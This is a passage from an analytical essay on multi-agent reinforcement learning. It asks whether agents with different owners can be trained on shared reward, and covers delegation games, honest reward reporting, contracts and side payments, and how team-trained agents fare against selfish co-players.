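Defenders of shared reward can answer that removing a dilemma is a normal way to deal with one. Baumann and colleagues observe that people often establish cooperation by changing the structure of a dilemma, and give the police and the courts as examples. Laws against theft threaten thieves with prison, and people don't usually object that this leaves the original problem unsolved. Dawes calls changing the payoffs the simplest proposal for getting people to cooperate. He says the result is "no longer a social dilemma", but does not regard this as an objection.

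Dawes is more concerned about who will change the payoffs and how. The usual answer is that a government should do it by force, but both rewards and policing cost money. He imagines a worker on a collective farm whose output helps pay for an agent to stop that worker from selling produce privately. The agent could have been farming too. People may end up cooperating but with less than if they had all cooperated freely, and sometimes enforcement costs more than the cooperation is worth.

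The planner experiment gives some reason to think these costs can be low. As defection became rare, the planner switched from rewarding cooperation to punishing defection, and the payments it had to make fell towards zero. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma still reached 91.4% when the planner could only move rewards between the two players, without adding outside money. But the planner could watch every move for free, whereas a real authority has to pay for supervision even when nobody is breaking the rules.

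The authority doesn't have to be a government. In *Governing the commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined communities that tried to manage shared natural resources through their own institutions. Some succeeded and others failed, and she wrote that researchers did not yet have the tools to explain why an institution works in one setting but not another.

Removing the dilemma is a legitimate solution when someone has the authority to do it. A company that owns every agent in a warehouse can train them on any reward it likes. The operator of an online marketplace can admit only traders who agree to be fined if their agents cheat. Researchers have this authority over every agent in their simulations, which makes it easy to forget that separate owners can each choose the reward only for their own agents. Those owners would have to agree before all their agents could be trained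 on a shared reward.

Shared reward also differs from law in that a fine reduces what the offender gains, while a shared training signal leaves the owner's payoffs unchanged. In this respect shared reward is more like a moral upbringing. Dawes notes that many people wouldn't rob a bank even if they were certain to get away with it, and society benefits from this without paying for a guard. But a person's conscience is hard to remove, whereas an owner who loses money because an agent cooperates can train another agent that doesn't cooperate.

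## Can rewards be summed when the agents have different owners?

When one company runs every robot in a warehouse, it gains whatever the robots gain, so the sum of their rewards is its own payoff. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect agents with identical goals to appear mainly when a single owner puts several agents to work on one task. An owner might do this because parts of the task have to happen in different places at once, because the task is too complex for one agent, or so that the others can carry on if one fails. Agents with different owners can also have nearly the same goal. For example, two self-driving cars on one road both lose far more from a crash than either could gain from risky overtaking.

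In most dealings between owners, however, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This is convenient for one user, but if every assistant did it, hardly anyone could find a table. Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing the agents' objectives will help when private, self-interested parties develop them independently.

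*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination. Vertical coordination is between a person and a machine that works for them. The person's wishes have priority, and if the machine serves the person perfectly, the two have the same interests. Horizontal coordination is among several people or organisations whose preferences all count. Training on a shared reward amounts to treating a horizontal problem as a vertical one, as if the whole group were a single owner.

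### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model this situation mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, only the agents choose strategies, but the agents and their owners have separate payoffs. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, minus 3 or 2 respectively if both cars choose the same road. The passengers may have different preferences. Control fails if a car takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the view, while cooperation fails if both cars do what their passengers want and get stuck in the same traffic.

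Sourbut and colleagues prove that even under perfect control, where agents share their owners' preferences exactly and pursue them without error, a game's only equilibrium can waste almost everything the owners could have gained. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, such agents would earn their owners 100 each if they cooperated, but they defect and earn them 1 each.

Shared reward restores cooperation but weakens owners' control of their agents. Sourbut and colleagues measure how closely an agent's preferences match its owner's, with 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. They also measure how closely the agents' preferences match each other, again with 1 for identical preferences. The versions of these measures that they use in their experiments give the following values for the running example.

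| | Agent and its owner | The two agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual reward** | 1 | 0.11 |
| **Shared reward** | 0.47 | 1 |

An owner that cares only about its own payoff would have to accept the drop from 1 to 0.47 in return for better cooperation. Whether it would accept depends on what it expects the other owner to do, which Sourbut and colleagues do not address.

### The owners' choice of training

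Suppose the two agents in the running example have different owners, and each owner decides separately whether to train its agent on individual or shared reward. An agent trained on individual reward defects, and one trained on shared reward cooperates. The owners' payoffs for each combination of choices are as follows, with the row owner's payoff first.

| | Column owner trains on the sum | Column owner trains on its own reward |
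|---|---|---|
| **Row owner trains on the sum** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row owner trains on its own reward** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The owners now face the original Prisoner's Dilemma, which shared reward had removed for the agents. Each owner does better with individual reward whatever the other chooses, so both choose it and get 1 each.

Giving the other side's payoff only partial weight doesn't help. The agent's behaviour switches at a weight of one third, so every other weight leads to one of the two rows in the table.

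But the dilemma reappears only in games where a team-trained agent cooperates even with a defector. In the game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2.5 and S = 0, the sum is 5 when both agents defect and only 4 when one does, so a team-trained agent does better to defect against a selfish one. Suppose that agents can tell how their co-players were trained and that two team-trained agents manage to settle on cooperation. An owner who switches to individual reward then gets 2.5 instead of 3, so training on the sum is an equilibrium between the owners. But an agent that had only met cooperative partners might not recognise the selfish one, and its owner would get 0. In the running example, a team-trained agent cooperates even if it recognises a defector, so its owner would need an agent trained differently, to withhold cooperation from defectors.

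*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) defines a meta-game, a game between the people who instruct the agents, in which each user describes their own payoffs to a learning agent that then plays for them many times. The game is "manipulation-free" if it is an equilibrium for all users to describe their payoffs truthfully. Often it is not. According to *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), earlier work by Kolumbus and Nisan showed that a user can gain by misinforming even an agent that learns well from experience. So an owner may have selfish reasons to train an agent on something other than the owner's own payoff. But the owner would choose whatever distortion benefits them, which need not be the sum of everyone's payoffs.

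Surveys about self-driving cars suggest that people feel the same temptation as the owners in the table. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy different cars. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs, and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In a third, participants scored self-sacrificing cars as highly on how comfortable they were with other people having them as on how moral they were, but lower on whether they would buy one themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this the classic signature of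 a social dilemma. However, the participants only imagined buying a car, and few people had experience of self-driving cars in 2015.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which cooperation improved when people handed their decisions to agents with restricted choices. Delegation seems to have worked as a commitment, since participants could not change course mid-game out of anger at what others had done. This helps when people would otherwise abandon a plan they had good reason to keep, but it does not help an owner who calmly prefers 4 to 3 before the game begins.

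### What are the owners adding up?

Even if all the owners were willing to train on the sum, they would have to agree on how to calculate it, because the numbers in a reward function have no natural unit. If an owner multiplies all its rewards by ten, an agent trained on those rewards alone has the same best policy as before. But agents trained on the sum now give that owner's interests ten times as much weight.

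Suppose two agents with different owners find an item that only one owner can have. It is worth 6 to the first owner and 1 to the second. If both owners report their rewards honestly, agents trained on the sum give the item to the first owner. If the second owner instead multiplies all its reported rewards by ten, the item appears to be worth 10 to that owner, so the agents give it to the second owner and the true total falls from 6 to 1. Nobody can detect the exaggeration from the second owner's choices, because multiplying all its rewards by the same number doesn't change its preferences. The first owner would naturally respond by exaggerating too, for example by multiplying its own reported rewards by a hundred.

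The owners could agree to a common range, with 0 for each owner's worst outcome and 1 for its best. If the item is all that is at stake, both then report 1 for getting it, and the agents can no longer tell which owner values it more. Two firms that care only about profit can avoid this problem by reporting in dollars, but they still have to report honestly. A researcher can read every agent's reward from the simulator, but a delivery company can't look up what a loading bay is worth to its competitor, which has good reasons both to keep the figure secret and to exaggerate it.

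Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, show that a common scale is not enough to keep reports honest. They study a company that trains one language model for several groups, which all report their rewards on the same scale. The training objective is the sum of these reported rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Under mild assumptions, a group that places some value on every possible output, but more on some than on others, can always gain by understating the value of the output it likes least. The trained model then produces more of what that group prefers.

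Sun and colleagues also tested two kinds of exaggeration with the language model Llama 2. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and another wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better either by overstating its size or by reporting a reward that penalised what the other group wanted.

Payments restore honesty by making each group cover the loss that its participation causes the others. In the item example, the second owner can still claim that the item is worth 10. It would then have to pay 6, the value the first owner would otherwise have received, for an item worth 1 to it, and would end up 5 worse off. If both are honest, the first owner receives the item and pays 1, for a net gain of 5. Neither can do better by lying. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) uses payments for the same purpose when decisions unfold over many steps,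 and also requires that nobody end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

Calculating these payments takes a lot of computation. To find out how much a group's participation harms the others, the company has to train another model without that group, so ten groups would need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved earlier in training, or stopping the extra runs early. Using saved versions requires no extra training but no longer guarantees that honesty is each group's best strategy. Stopping early keeps that guarantee, but some payments may become negative, meaning the company has to pay the group.

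Doing without payments has drawbacks too. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider k people whose reported preferences determine how an AI system behaves, with the aim of maximising their average reward. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that makes honesty everyone's best policy achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average. Such a method must behave like a voting rule that either always follows one particular person or only ever considers two fixed options. If the method doesn't protect against dishonesty, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. These are worst cases, and with further assumptions Kleine Buening and colleagues can nearly remove the incentive to lie by using the median of the reports, because an extreme report affects a median much less than an average.

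Honest owners may also disagree about whether to maximise a sum. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) points out that owners can reasonably hold different views of fairness and train their agents accordingly, and that the agents can then fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents achieve nothing unless they choose the same plan. Plan A gives the owners 5 and 1, and plan B gives them 2 each. An agent trained to maximise the total chooses A, while an agent trained to help the worse-off owner chooses B. Both owners then get nothing, even though both agents learned to consider everyone's interests.

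### Owners who expect different things

Even if the owners report honestly, use a common unit and agree to maximise a sum, a further difficulty arises when their beliefs differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies one machine that makes decisions for several owners. It looks for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would give one owner a higher expected payoff, by that owner's own beliefs, without giving another a lower one. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi says that if the owners have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs with fixed weights. A shared reward is such a sum, with equal weights. Critch and Russell show that the theorem fails when the owners' beliefs differ.

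Suppose a machine has to give an indivisible prize worth 1 to one of two owners after a coin lands. The first owner thinks the probability of heads is 0.9, and the second thinks it is 0.1. If the machine picks an owner at random with equal odds, each expects 0.5. If it gives the prize to the first owner on heads and the second on tails, each expects 0.9. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet between them. Maximizing a fixed weighted sum of their rewards gives the machine no reason to follow the coin, because each owner values the prize the same after heads as after tails. With unequal weights, the machine always gives the prize to the owner with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, both choices produce the same sum, so the machine might follow the coin, but only as an arbitrary way to break the tie.

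That lucky tie cannot occur in Critch and Russell's example. Alice and Bob will receive a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total they actually receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Always give it to Alice | 30 | 0 | 30 |
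| Alice gets it if red, Bob if green | 27 | 27 | 30 |

If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, a machine maximising the fixed sum always splits the cake. Above two thirds, Alice always gets all of it, and below one third, Bob does. At either boundary, splitting the cake and giving it all to one of them score equally, but the machine still can't give each of them an expected 27.

A Pareto-optimal machine has to use each owner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that owner. It also has to change their weights as it learns more. An owner's weight at any moment is proportional to

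starting weight × probability that the owner had assigned to what the machine has observed.

If Alice and Bob begin with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights are now in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the owners had held the same beliefs, their weights would have changed by the same factor, and the fixed sum would have been correct.

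This result is about what owners would agree to beforehand, so it may not count against the sum as a measure of how well they do. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. Splitting it always produces a total of 40, and betting on it always produces 30, so an outsider who cares only about the total should prefer to split it. Critch and Russell also assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they note that the owners would have to honour the agreement after losing their bets. Bob may be less willing to honour it once he has seen a red cake.

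But the terms owners would accept matter when they are free to refuse. Critch (2017) warns in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that if a jointly owned machine isn't attractive enough, the parties will obtain separate machines that compete with each other. Two companies with opposite market forecasts may each expect to do better with separate machines than under a fixed sum of their rewards.

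### Could someone impose the sum?

Defenders of shared reward can reply that it need not depend on the owners' goodwill. A regulator could require every agent to train on the sum, a platform could make it a condition of entry, or a single developer could supply everyone's agents. Each of these measures changes the owners' game by removing the option of individual reward. Dafoe and colleagues call this the planner perspective, because it starts from the welfare of a population instead of one member's goals. They add that a competent planner needs to understand the individuals' interests.

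A developer shared by all the agents seems to need the least new authority, since it already trains them. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a few AI providers each advise many clients, who meet at random and always follow the advice. Each provider wants to maximise its own clients' total payoff. The paper presents this model as a possible future, not a description of current AI systems. In online advertising, though, one company may already bid on behalf of several advertisers who want the same advertising space.

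In the running example, a client who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. If a provider advises a share p of all players, the other player is also its client with probability p, so cooperating changes its clients' total by 3p − 1 on average. The provider therefore recommends cooperation once it advises more than a third of the players. No one has to impose this, because the provider has an interest in both players' gains when both are its clients.

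A rival with few clients has no such reason to recommend cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Shaki and colleagues work through, players get −2 each for mutual cooperation and −4 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the players and the other 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider's clients cooperate and average −2.3, while the small provider's clients defect and average −0.4. Everyone does better than the −4 they would get if all players defected, but each of the large provider's clients would do better still by moving to the rival. The model keeps clients with the same provider, and Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that allowing them to switch would change it. Owners who could switch would face the choice-of-training game again, but would choose a developer instead of a reward.

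A regulator or platform would therefore need authority over every agent that can enter the game, including those from new developers. It would also have to inspect how owners train their agents, because an owner could retrain an agent after it cooperated in a test. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models the regulator's problem with two owners who each choose an AI agent from those available. It calculates the equilibria of their choices, then measures how fair and efficient the results are. A regulator who instead assumed that both owners would pick the most cooperative agent could badly misjudge a rule.

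The regulator would also need each owner's payoffs in a common unit and would have to update them as circumstances changed. Owners who expect to gain by exaggerating to each other would have the same reason to exaggerate to a regulator. Payments can make honesty worthwhile, but the regulator has to be able to collect them.

Owners may also refuse to use the technology if its objective is compulsory. In the last of Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise total deaths. They warn that by delaying the adoption of safer cars, such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevents. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a similar pattern in Britain and Japan, where fewer people said they would buy a car with any particular compulsory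 setting than when no setting was mentioned. People can object to a compulsory sum because they care about others in a different way, not only because they are selfish. Most of the Japanese respondents wanted cars to give priority to pedestrians.

A regulator with this much power might not need to control training. In the running example, where defecting gains an owner 1, a fine of 2 for each defection would make cooperation the better choice for every selfish owner, and the regulator would only have to see what the agents did. Fines are harder to apply in a game such as Clean Up, where someone has to decide which agents have done too little cleaning.

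## Can self-interested owners agree to share rewards by contract?

When owners choose separately how to train their agents, they face the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and an authority that imposed a shared reward on them would need sweeping powers. A better reply from defenders of sharing is that selfish owners might commit themselves to it because they would both benefit. In the running example, two owners get 1 each without an agreement and 3 each under an agreement that leads both agents to cooperate, so both have a reason to sign.

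Under such a contract, the owners share their actual gains, such as profits, not just a training signal. This changes each owner's own payoff. An owner can then train its agent selfishly, to maximize only what that owner will have after the transfers, and the agent will cooperate if the transfers are large enough.

### How much do the owners have to share?

Willis and colleagues calculate the smallest transfer that works. Each of n players keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. A player that earns rᵢ in the game ends up with

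r′ᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other players' rewards).

Each player keeps a share s of their own reward. At s = 1 nobody gives anything away, and at s = 1/n rewards are fully pooled, so everyone gets the average. The game's self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is still each player's best reply to whatever the others do.

In the two-player running example, each player's final payoff is s times its own reward plus 1 − s times the other's. Against a cooperator, cooperating brings 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 and defecting brings 4s. Against a defector, cooperating brings 4(1 − s) and defecting brings 1. In both cases, cooperating is better if s is below 3/4, and the players are indifferent if s is exactly 3/4.

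Each owner therefore has to give up only slightly more than a quarter of its payoff, compared with half under full pooling. This agrees with the earlier result that a player cooperates once it gives the other's payoff more than a third of the weight of its own. If both owners hand over exactly a quarter, each receives three quarters of its own payoff and a quarter of the other's, which puts the weight at exactly a third. The payoffs when both hand over 30% are as follows:

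| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| **Row defects** | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Owners in larger groups usually have to share more of their rewards. Suppose a cooperator still gives up 1 and creates a benefit of 3, but the benefit is split equally among all the other players. The self-interest level is 3/(n + 2), so ten owners could keep at most a quarter of their rewards, and a hundred owners about 3%. Each owner receives only a small part of the benefit from any one cooperator, so it has less to offer in return. But if each player's cooperation helps just one other player, owners can keep up to three quarters in a group of any size, because each owner can give the rewards it shares to the one player who helps it.

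### Sharing in longer games

Nobody can read the self-interest level of games such as Clean Up off a payoff table, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training agents in three games from the Melting Pot collection. They first trained each agent on its own reward, starting with one player and adding others one at a time. They then lowered s in steps and trained the agents for another 9,000 episodes at each step. Their estimate is the largest s at which the total reward was not significantly below the best they measured.

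Starting from selfish agents was meant to make the test harder. If agents abandon selfish habits at a given s, cooperation at that level probably doesn't depend on a lucky start.

| | Agents | Largest share they could keep | Share under full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commons Harvest** | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.14 |
| **Clean Up** | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.14 |
| **Externality Mushrooms** | 5 | Sharing did not help | 0.20 |

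In Commons Harvest, a version of the Harvest orchard, the average total rose abruptly from 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. The boundary in Clean Up is less certain because the total rose only from 4,173 to 4,613 across it, and there were just five training runs.

In both games, agents trained at the estimated level did better than agents trained with full pooling. Willis and colleagues suggest that when an agent keeps more of its own reward, it can more easily learn which of its actions were rewarded.

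Sharing also changes who benefits from the division of labour in Clean Up. In one recorded run, an agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples, but it still received some of the apples the others picked. If each agent keeps a quarter of its rewards and splits the rest equally among the others, and the six pickers pick equal amounts, the cleaner's owner gets 12.5% of the apples and each of the other owners gets 14.6%.

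Sharing rewards slightly reduced the total in Externality Mushrooms, even though it looks like a social dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, green ones reward everyone equally, and blue ones reward everyone except the eater. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating green ones, because the others then eat more of them too. Agents that started learning in the full group never discovered this and ate almost only red ones. Sharing could only have removed a conflict of interest, and their poor results came from this failure to learn.

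These experiments measure how much sharing is enough. They don't test whether selfish parties would agree to it, because the researchers set s themselves.

### Payments for particular actions

Owners can also agree on payments for particular actions without otherwise changing their rewards. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a formal contract, a rule that moves rewards between agents depending on their actions and the state of the game. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. Agents can still take any action afterwards, but they make or receive the payments the contract attaches to it.

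Suppose a contract in the running example requires a defector to pay x to a cooperator. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Against a cooperator, a player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 − x by defecting. Against a defector, a player gets x by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When x = 1, a player no longer gains by defecting, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. When x is above 1, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The payoffs for x = 1.5 are as follows.

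| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Row defects** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Both players cooperate under this contract, so neither pays. A player gets 3 by accepting it, compared with 1 from mutual defection after rejecting it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If agents can observe the whole state of the game and write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. In their experiments, agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts to learn the value of each, then learned which to propose and accept. In one game, an ambulance that loses 100 for every step of delay can transfer reward to the cars in front, which lose only 1 per step, to let it through. In the ambulance game, as well as in Clean Up and a version of Harvest,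 agents with contracts almost always matched or exceeded the total achieved by a single controller trained to run all of them. But the researchers designed the possible contracts by hand for each game, such as a transfer of reward for each piece of waste removed from the river.

Language-model agents can write their own contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 four one-move dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. On a scale from 0% for universal defection to 100% for universal cooperation, the models averaged 7% without contracts. They averaged 80% when each could propose a contract, vote on the proposals and decide whether to accept the winning one. This was the best result of the arrangements tested, which included repeating the game and showing players each other's past behaviour.

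Contracts benefited some models more than others. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. An owner's payoff can therefore depend on how well its agent negotiates.

Tewolde and colleagues also point out that everyone rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium, because one agent signing alone achieves nothing. So the stronger theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues seems to hold only if agents accept a good offer even when they expect others to refuse it.

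### Dividing the gain

A contract may benefit everyone, but not equally. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the proposing agent takes the whole improvement. In the running example, it could demand a fee of 2 for signing. Both players would then cooperate, and the proposer would end up with 5 and the other player with 1, which is what the other player would have got without a contract. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't reliably fix this, and the total reward may then fall below its maximum.

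Sharing rewards can be just as contentious. Willis and colleagues consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player's payoffs are three times the other's, so that mutual cooperation earns them 9 and 3. If they pool their rewards and split them equally, each gets 6. Both do better than under mutual defection, which gives them 3 and 1, but the first player can reasonably object to handing over a third of what it earned. An owner may also refuse to sign because it expects to do well without a contract. In Chicken, a player that expects its opponent to give way can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under an agreement to cooperate.

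If the owners can't agree, one can still offer a payment on its own. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies owners who decide what their agents will pay other agents during repeated play. Suppose one owner in the running example promises 1.1 whenever the other owner's agent cooperates. The other agent then does better by cooperating, whichever move the first agent makes. But the first owner's agent does best by defecting, so the first owner gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 and the other gets 1.1. Both get more than the 1 each from mutual defection, but their total is 4 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation.

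Promises can even make matters worse, because an owner can use them to commit itself to a selfish action. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of two drivers heading towards each other. The pair does best if the first swerves and the second goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2 respectively. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if exactly that happens. The second driver then knows that the first will go straight to avoid the payment, so the second swerves instead. The first driver gets 2, the second gets 0, and nobody pays anything.

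Geffner and colleagues show that parties can avoid this problem by making promises in small steps and continuing only while everyone agrees. If anyone tries to exploit the process, the others stop it before the promises have changed the game much.

### Sharing without a binding agreement

A transfer that works when both owners make it can fail when only one does. If one owner in the running example gives away 30% of its payoff and the other gives nothing, the first owner's agent still defects. The second owner's agent then gets 1.3 by defecting and 1.2 by cooperating, so it defects too. The first owner ends up with 0.7, less than if it had shared nothing.

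Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, found that giving learning agents the option to share rewards isn't enough to overcome this difficulty. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent chose in every round whether to cooperate and whether to share, and the rewards were split only if both chose to share. Both agents learned to defect and share nothing.

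In another version, the agents could swap shares in each other's future rewards. They learned to cooperate, but slowly. When they could trade in steps of 10%, each ended up with about 40% of its own rewards and 60% of the other's. This was far more sharing than cooperation required in that game, where each could have kept almost two thirds of its own rewards. The swaps probably worked because an agent could not take back its shares without the other's consent. In the first version, an agent could defect and refuse to share in the same round.

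Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018) studied larger groups in *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, simulating markets of 10, 50 or 100 producers in which overproduction reduces everyone's earnings. Some agents could choose how much of their earnings to give away, divided equally among all the others. Total earnings rose with the number of sharing agents, but agents that shared nothing earned more than those that shared. Belzner and colleagues conclude that choosing whether to share is itself a dilemma. Comparing the two groups doesn't quite prove this, because an agent that stops sharing also reduces the number of sharers and may end up earning less.

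In the ten-player version of the running example, an owner gains by staying out of the contract if the other nine still go ahead with it. Each cooperator gives up 1 and gives each of the other nine players one third. If all ten owners sign a contract that makes their agents cooperate, they get 3 each. If one owner stays out and defects, that owner gets 4 and the nine signers get 2.67 each. The owners could agree that the contract will be void unless all ten sign, which would leave a lone refuser with 1. But after a refusal, the other nine would still rather go ahead and get 2.67 each than get 1, so the refuser may not believe that they would void the contract.

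More owners can leave for the same reason until only five signers remain. None of the five has a reason to leave, because four cooperators would get just 1 each, the same as with no contract. With five signers, each signer gets 1.33 and each of the five outsiders gets 2.67. This problem doesn't arise with only two owners, because if one refuses, nobody is left to cooperate with them.

### Enforcement and evidence

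An agent in the model of Christoffersen and colleagues can't break a contract, because the payments are part of its reward. But a real owner whose agent has defected can refuse to pay. In the running example with a payment of 1.5, the owner would then keep 4 instead of 2.5, and defecting would be as tempting as it was without the contract. Willis and colleagues mention courts, self-executing computer code and agents that inspect each other's programs as possible ways to enforce an agreement. A court is still an authority, but it needs less power than a regulator that imposes a shared reward, because it only has to enforce what the owners signed.

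The court also needs evidence. If the contract shares profits, someone must check them, and each owner has a reason to report less than it earned. If the contract penalises defection, someone must check what the agents did, which in games such as Clean Up is as hard for a court as for a regulator. Sharing profits has the advantage that the owners can agree once, in advance, without listing every action that deserves a payment.

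Both kinds of contract also need payments in something worth the same to everyone, as money usually is for companies. Tewolde and colleagues note that such payments are often impossible, for example when someone is attached to an object that means nothing to anyone else.

### Is it still the same dilemma?

A contract changes the game by adding a stage where the owners can commit themselves and by altering what they receive afterwards. By Binmore's standard, owners who cooperate under a contract have therefore not shown that cooperation is rational in the original Prisoner's Dilemma. If courts stopped enforcing the contract, the owners would have the same reason to defect as before.

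Owners can agree to share rewards for selfish reasons and fund the arrangement from what they already have, so sharing doesn't need an altruist or an authority to introduce it. Their cooperation may still harm others. Kolumbus and colleagues show that bidders whose agents can pay each other may keep prices so low in some auctions that the seller earns almost nothing.

Contracts also provide a limited justification for training on shared reward. If the owners have agreed to pool all rewards equally, each owner's payoff is the average of those rewards, so an agent trained on shared reward is trained on exactly what its owner will receive. Without such an agreement, the agent is still trained to raise its co-players' rewards, even though their owners have not agreed to share them.

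## How do team-trained agents fare against selfish co-players?

Owners without a contract can't be sure that the other side will send an agent trained on shared reward. In most experiments, team-trained agents earn far less against selfish co-players than among themselves, and the selfish co-players benefit. This may be because a defector can exploit an agent that maximises the sum of rewards without lowering that sum. It may also be because agents that train only with other team-trained agents rarely meet a defector.

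### The objective and the lack of exposure

In the running example, an agent that maximises the shared reward cooperates even when it can predict that its co-player will defect, because cooperating yields a shared reward of 4 instead of 2. The agent has learned its task correctly, so better learning would not protect its owner.

In a repeated game, punishing a selfish co-player can raise the total shared reward if it persuades them to cooperate. If one round of defection is enough to do this, that round lowers the shared reward from 4 to 2, and each later round of mutual cooperation raises it from 4 to 6. Punishment therefore raises the total if more than one round of cooperation follows. If it works only one time in ten, each success must lead to more than ten rounds of cooperation for punishment to raise the total on average.

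Defecting against a defector earns an agent's owner 1 instead of 0, even if the co-player never changes its behaviour. An agent that maximises the sum of both players' rewards will defect to get the co-player to cooperate, but not just to protect its owner.

Giving weight to the other side's payoff can even be an advantage when opponents adapt. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) used simulations and mathematical analysis to show that selfish learning is evolutionarily unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. If evolution acts on long-run payoffs, it favours learning rules that include some concern for others. But these results are about opponents that learn. If a co-player's policy is fixed, punishment can't change it, and in the running example an agent that maximises the sum of payoffs will keep cooperating.

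A separate problem is that once team-trained agents have learned to cooperate, self-play gives them no further practice with defectors. Nothing else in their training determines how they will respond to one, so they may keep cooperating.

The variant of the running example in which mutual defection pays 2.5 each separates the two causes. In that variant, even a team-trained agent gets more reward by defecting against a defector. If it cooperates instead, the cause is lack of exposure to defectors, and training with more varied partners, including defectors, should teach it to defect.

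In the original running example, training with co-players who defect no matter what would only strengthen the agent's habit of cooperating with them. More varied partners can teach an agent how to raise the shared reward in more situations, including how to punish co-players who respond to punishment, but they don't give the agent a reason to put its owner first.

### A language model trained on the sum

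In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested team-trained language models in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of a round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other.

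Each player sends one message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims total ten or fewer, each player gets what it claimed. If they total more, the players divide the coins in proportion to their claims, so if both claim all ten, each gets five. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

The players do best as a pair if they report their hands honestly and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. This earns them 100 points a round, or an average of 50 each if both win equally often. But the player with the losing hand is tempted to claim coins too. If it claims all ten, it gains 5 points and the other player loses 50. If both players always claim all ten, they average 27.5 each.

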